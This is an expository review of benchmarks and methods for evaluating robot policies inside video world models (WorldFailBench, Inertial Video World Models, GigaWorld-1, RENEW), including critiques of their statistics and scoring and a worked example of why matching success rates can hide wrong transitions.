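Testing robots is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 test runs. Many groups therefore run the policy inside a video world model instead. The policy picks an action based on a generated image, the model generates the next image, and this repeats until the task ends.

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies also fail in the same way in the generated world. Their main experiment covers 20 two-armed tasks, with a conventional simulator as the ground truth. They ran five policies 50 times on each task in the simulator, and ran the same policies in seven world models started from corresponding scenes. Two experts labelled every failure as a planning error (such as reaching for the wrong object) or an execution error (such as dropping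 the right one), and noted the stage at which it occurred.

In a separate test, they searched the simulator for pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate differed sharply. They selected 60 pairs, in which the two scenes differ in the position, orientation or size of an object, and checked whether each world model reproduced the change in success rate. They also compared repeated simulator runs to measure how much the results vary by chance.

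| Measure | Simulator rerun | Best world model | Worst world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates across policies | 0.94 | 0.60 | −0.31 |
| Correlation of failure rates at each stage | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| Average error in the frequency of failure types, percentage points | 6.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| Right direction of change, object position | 100% | 69% | 49% |
| Right direction of change, object orientation | 95% | 59% | 26% |
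| Right direction of change, object size | 100% | 76% | 29% |

The model DW05 had the best correlation on success rates but scored only 0.05 on failure stages. In a task where a robot sorts blocks by size, one policy in reality failed at grasping the small block in 66% of runs and at placing it in 16%. In the DreamDojo world model, the figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on it would have tried to improve the placing.

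The world models also made policies look less sensitive to their surroundings than they were. In 400 of 420 comparisons, they understated the change in success rate between two neighbouring scenes. In the most striking case, the success rate of a policy that had to adjust a bottle fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

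Each correlation in the table is based on only five policies per task, and three of these are the same policy trained on different amounts of data. The simulator's success check scored the reference runs, while two AI models judged the videos of the generated runs and an expert settled disagreements. Some of the discrepancy may therefore come from the judging. The reruns don't measure how much, but the gap between 0.90 and 0.10 is probably too large for the judging to explain.

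### Comparing success rates with real robots

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Inertial Video World Models*, compared the success rates that five video world models, including their own, predict for real robot policies. Their model carries the existing scene forward from image to image, while most others regenerate it. They ran each of four versions of a robot policy 18 times on each of two tasks, opening and closing a drawer. People judged from the final image whether the drawer was in the right position.

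| Policy | Success in their world model | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Begin | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| RT-1-X | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| RT-1 15% | 58.3% | 79.7% |
| Converged | 69.4% | 87.1% |

The new model's mean error was 15.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for WorldGym, the next best model, and 29.0, 31.7 and 42.1 for the other three. The new model also ranked the four policies correctly.

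With 18 runs in each cell, even a perfect world model would show an average error of roughly 6 points by chance. The 5.5-point lead over WorldGym is about one standard error, so it could easily be luck, though the leads over the other three are harder to explain that way. Only one success separates the two middle policies, 21 out of 36 against 20. The real success rates also come from separate physical trials published by an earlier project. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the results as a comparison of policies and don't claim that individual runs match.

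The pattern of errors resembles the one in *WorldFailBench*. The model overrates the worst policy and underrates the other three, so the gap between worst and best shrinks from 87 points to 56. A developer could still use the model to discard a very bad policy, but would have trouble telling a good one from a slightly better one.

Ma and colleagues studied on a larger scale what makes a world model good for evaluating policies. Their benchmark, WMBench, pairs real robot runs with generated ones for eight kinds of task. They also drew 324,000 generated video segments from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public competition, chaining 20 to 30 segments for each complete run. They conclude that realistic images matter less than faithfully following the robot's actions over a long run. They then built GigaWorld-1 on these principles and report that it beat strong alternatives by 14.9% on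 their main measure of agreement. Because they designed both the benchmark and the winning model, an independent test would be more convincing.

Their scoring also combines outcome accuracy with video quality. Annotators gave each run 3 points for the right outcome with good video, 2 for the right outcome with poor video, 1 for the wrong outcome with good video, and 0 for the wrong outcome with poor video. A model that always produces good video but gets only half the outcomes right would average 2.0, while a model that always produces poor video but gets 70% of outcomes right would average 1.4. The scale also doesn't distinguish false successes from false failures, so a developer who wants to know whether a model is too optimistic, for instance when a gripper has to make firm contact with an object, has to count the two separately.

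### Repairing the regions that a policy exploits

When new data are expensive or dangerous to collect, an exploitable error is easier to find than to correct. Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking people rather than collecting more data. Someone who can't demonstrate how to drive a robot through a maze can still see that it shouldn't pass through a wall. Their method, RENEW, shows a person two imagined transitions and asks which is more realistic, not which is more successful, because a person judging success might choose the shortcut through the wall.

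RENEW uses the world model's probabilities to predict which of two outcomes a person will find more realistic. If the model gives a step through a wall a probability of 0.6 and staying in place a probability of 0.3, the predicted chance that the person picks the step through the wall is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or two thirds. When the person instead picks staying in place, training on that answer lowers the probability of the step through the wall relative to that of staying in place. To avoid wasting questions, RENEW trains three networks and asks mostly about states where they disagree.

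In one experiment, each network learned a maze from 500 transitions, then trained on 1,600 answers selected uniformly or by disagreement. The table gives the percentage of transitions that the model predicted correctly, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Maze | Before | Uniform questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
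| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while uniform questions made it worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suspect that uniform questions led the model to overwrite transitions it had already learned correctly.

A program that knew the true transitions gave the answers instead of people, so the experiment doesn't show how the method copes with human mistakes. The main results also measure how accurate the transitions are, not how well a plan made inside the repaired model works in the real maze. In a maze with 50 open cells and four moves from each, 97.2% accuracy still leaves five or six wrong transitions, and a plan will fail if it relies on even one that goes through a wall.

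RENEW can also overlook errors that all three networks share. If they learned from the same habitual trajectories, they may all predict the same false shortcut, and the method will rarely query people about it. People can judge only errors they can see, such as an agent inside a wall. They wouldn't notice that a model used 0.5 for the strength of the reactor's jacket when the true value is 1.0.

### What agreement on success rates shows about the transitions

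A success rate records only whether each run succeeded, so very different transition mechanisms can produce the same rate. Suppose a robot has to grasp a cup and put it on a shelf. In reality it grasps the cup 60% of the time and then places it successfully 90% of the time, which gives a success rate of 54%. In the world model it grasps the cup 90% of the time and then places it successfully 60% of the time, which also gives 54%. More runs with this policy would not reveal a difference in success rates.

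The difference matters when the engineer changes the policy. If she perfects the grasp, the real success rate rises to 90%, but the model predicts 60%. If she follows the model and perfects the placing instead, she expects a 90% success rate and gets 60%.

Agreement on success rates is therefore evidence about the value of the tested policies on the tested tasks and starting scenes. That can be enough for a developer to choose among them, as implied by Zhu and colleagues' result about models with wrong transitions and correct values. Agreement is more informative when the policies fail in different ways. In the cup example, a second policy with a better grasp would have exposed the error, but a copy of the first would not.

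If the predicted success rate differs from the real one by more than chance would explain, the error might lie in the program or person that judges success, the translation of the robot's commands into the model's input, or the model's transitions. The engineer can tell these apart by comparing states directly. She puts the cup in the same place several times, carries out the same commands in reality and in the model, and records where the gripper and cup end up after each stage. She then repeats this with commands the current policy would not have chosen.
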